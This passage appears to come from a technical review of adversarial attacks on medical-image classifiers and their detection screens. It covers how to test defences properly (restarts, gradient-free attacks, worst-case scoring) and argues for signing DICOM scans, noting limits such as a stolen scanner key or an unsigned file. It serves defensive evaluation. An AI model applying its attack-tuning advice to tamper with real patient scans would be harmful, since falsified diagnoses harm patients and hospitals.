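The penalty is zero for any accepted image, so the attack doesn't overshoot and produce the misleading AUCs near 0 seen in earlier experiments. The designer should set both acceptance limits on clean scans beforehand. The attack should then try several penalty weights and keep the best result for each scan, since using one weight for every scan can make a weak detector look strong.

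A search can also fail even when the detector is vulnerable. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that robust detectors often have flat regions, where every unit in some layer is switched off and the gradient is zero. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. On digits, where the budget was large, that point was often in a flat region, so the attack made no progress. The choice of starting points and the use of several restarts made a big difference. If a search has a 30% chance of success on each vulnerable scan and the tries are independent, one start finds about 30% of those scans and five starts find about 83%.

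Even that was not enough for some methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues would have greatly overestimated their robustness without images transferred from attacks on other models. They scored each image by its worst result across all the attacks, which is the right way to combine them because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

At least one attack should not use exact gradients, like the boundary attack that broke the generative classifiers on CIFAR-10. If a gradient-free search outperforms the gradient attack, the gradients were misleading, and the gradient attack's result is weak evidence of how robust the screen is. Replacing the score with a smoother substitute can also get around misleading gradients, as it did for Levy and colleagues. They also recommend repeating failed searches and combining attacks built on several models.

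Running an adaptive attack with an unlimited budget is an easy way to check that the attack itself works. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace a healthy film with another patient's film that shows a collapsed lung. The screen would accept about 95% of such films at the usual threshold, and a good classifier would give most of them the label the attacker wants. An adaptive attack that still fails on most films with an unlimited budget must therefore be defective, and its failure at a budget of one grey level is not evidence that the defence works.

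The result should be the share of all attempts that produced the diagnosis the attacker wanted without raising an alarm. Reporting the classifier's error rate and the detector's AUC separately can hide a conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, or suggest one where none exists. For medical images, testers should also save each altered scan in the format the hospital uses and reload it before scoring, in case rounding undoes the attack.

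Levy and colleagues recommend that designers attack their own defences and publish the attempt. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this with CCU, which two of them had helped to build. But an outside team has less reason to stop early. Levy and colleagues broke the two Gaussian screens for medical images after both had passed their designers' tests.

### Protecting the scan instead of the model

Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should put more effort into securing their networks and devices than into detecting adversarial images. They reason that medical imaging has an advantage over most other uses of image classifiers, because a hospital's scans normally go from its own machines to its own archive and then to its own workstations. Outsiders who can't reach the files along the way can't alter them, however well they know the classifier. A self-driving car, by contrast, has to accept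 whatever is on the road, and a malware scanner has to accept files that the attacker wrote.

Levy and colleagues mention attackers whom a screen's designer might not anticipate, including patients who exaggerate a fracture to get earlier treatment and extortionists who alter an unknown number of scans and demand money to reveal which ones. The extortionists wouldn't need to fool a classifier, because doubt about the whole archive would cause the harm.

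Levy and colleagues argue that outsiders do get access, citing more than 500 American healthcare organisations that reported breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people, and a billion medical images that were exposed online. These cases of stolen or exposed data show that attackers can reach the files, but they aren't examples of anyone altering a scan to mislead a classifier.

Access control can fail, so Levy and colleagues also recommend digital signatures. When the scanner creates an image, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. It then encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds and stores the result in the file. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for this, and some scanners can fill it. Before the classifier analyses the scan, its software recomputes the hash, decrypts the stored one with the scanner's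 public key, and compares the two.

Checking a file's hash avoids the weaknesses that made density screens easy to attack. A hash changes completely if one pixel becomes one grey level brighter, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. With a 256-bit hash, a given altered file has about one chance in $2^{256}$ of matching. The check has no threshold for an attacker to aim at, and no change is too small for it to detect. It also doesn't produce false alarms on unusual patients, because it doesn't depend on what the image shows.

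### What a signature doesn't cover

A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. An attacker who controls the scanner, or has copied its private key, can give an altered image a valid signature, and the hospital might then trust that image more than an unsigned one.

Signatures also do not detect honest mistakes. A wrist film that a technician sends to the chest model still has a valid signature, as does a blurred film or a film of a child. A hospital that adopts signatures still needs another way to catch these cases.

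Several programs may legitimately resize a scan, compress it, or cut its brightness range down to a window before it reaches the classifier, and each of these steps changes the hash. The simplest solution is to check the signature on the original file, then do all the processing in software the hospital controls. If another system has to process the scan first, that system needs its own signing key, and everyone who relies on the result has to trust that system as well.

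The hospital also needs a rule for files that have no signature. An attacker can delete a signature, so accepting every unsigned scan would make the check pointless. Rejecting them all would shut out older scans and those from machines that can't sign. Levy and colleagues suggest enabling signatures wherever possible and verifying them before any analysis, which leaves each hospital to decide how to handle unsigned scans.

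The argument for a closed network is weakest where outsiders supply the images. An insurer that uses a classifier to check claims receives scans from clinics and patients who may profit from a particular diagnosis. It could require signatures from registered scanners, which would stop patients from submitting scans they had edited at home, but a dishonest clinic could still sign whatever its own scanner produced.
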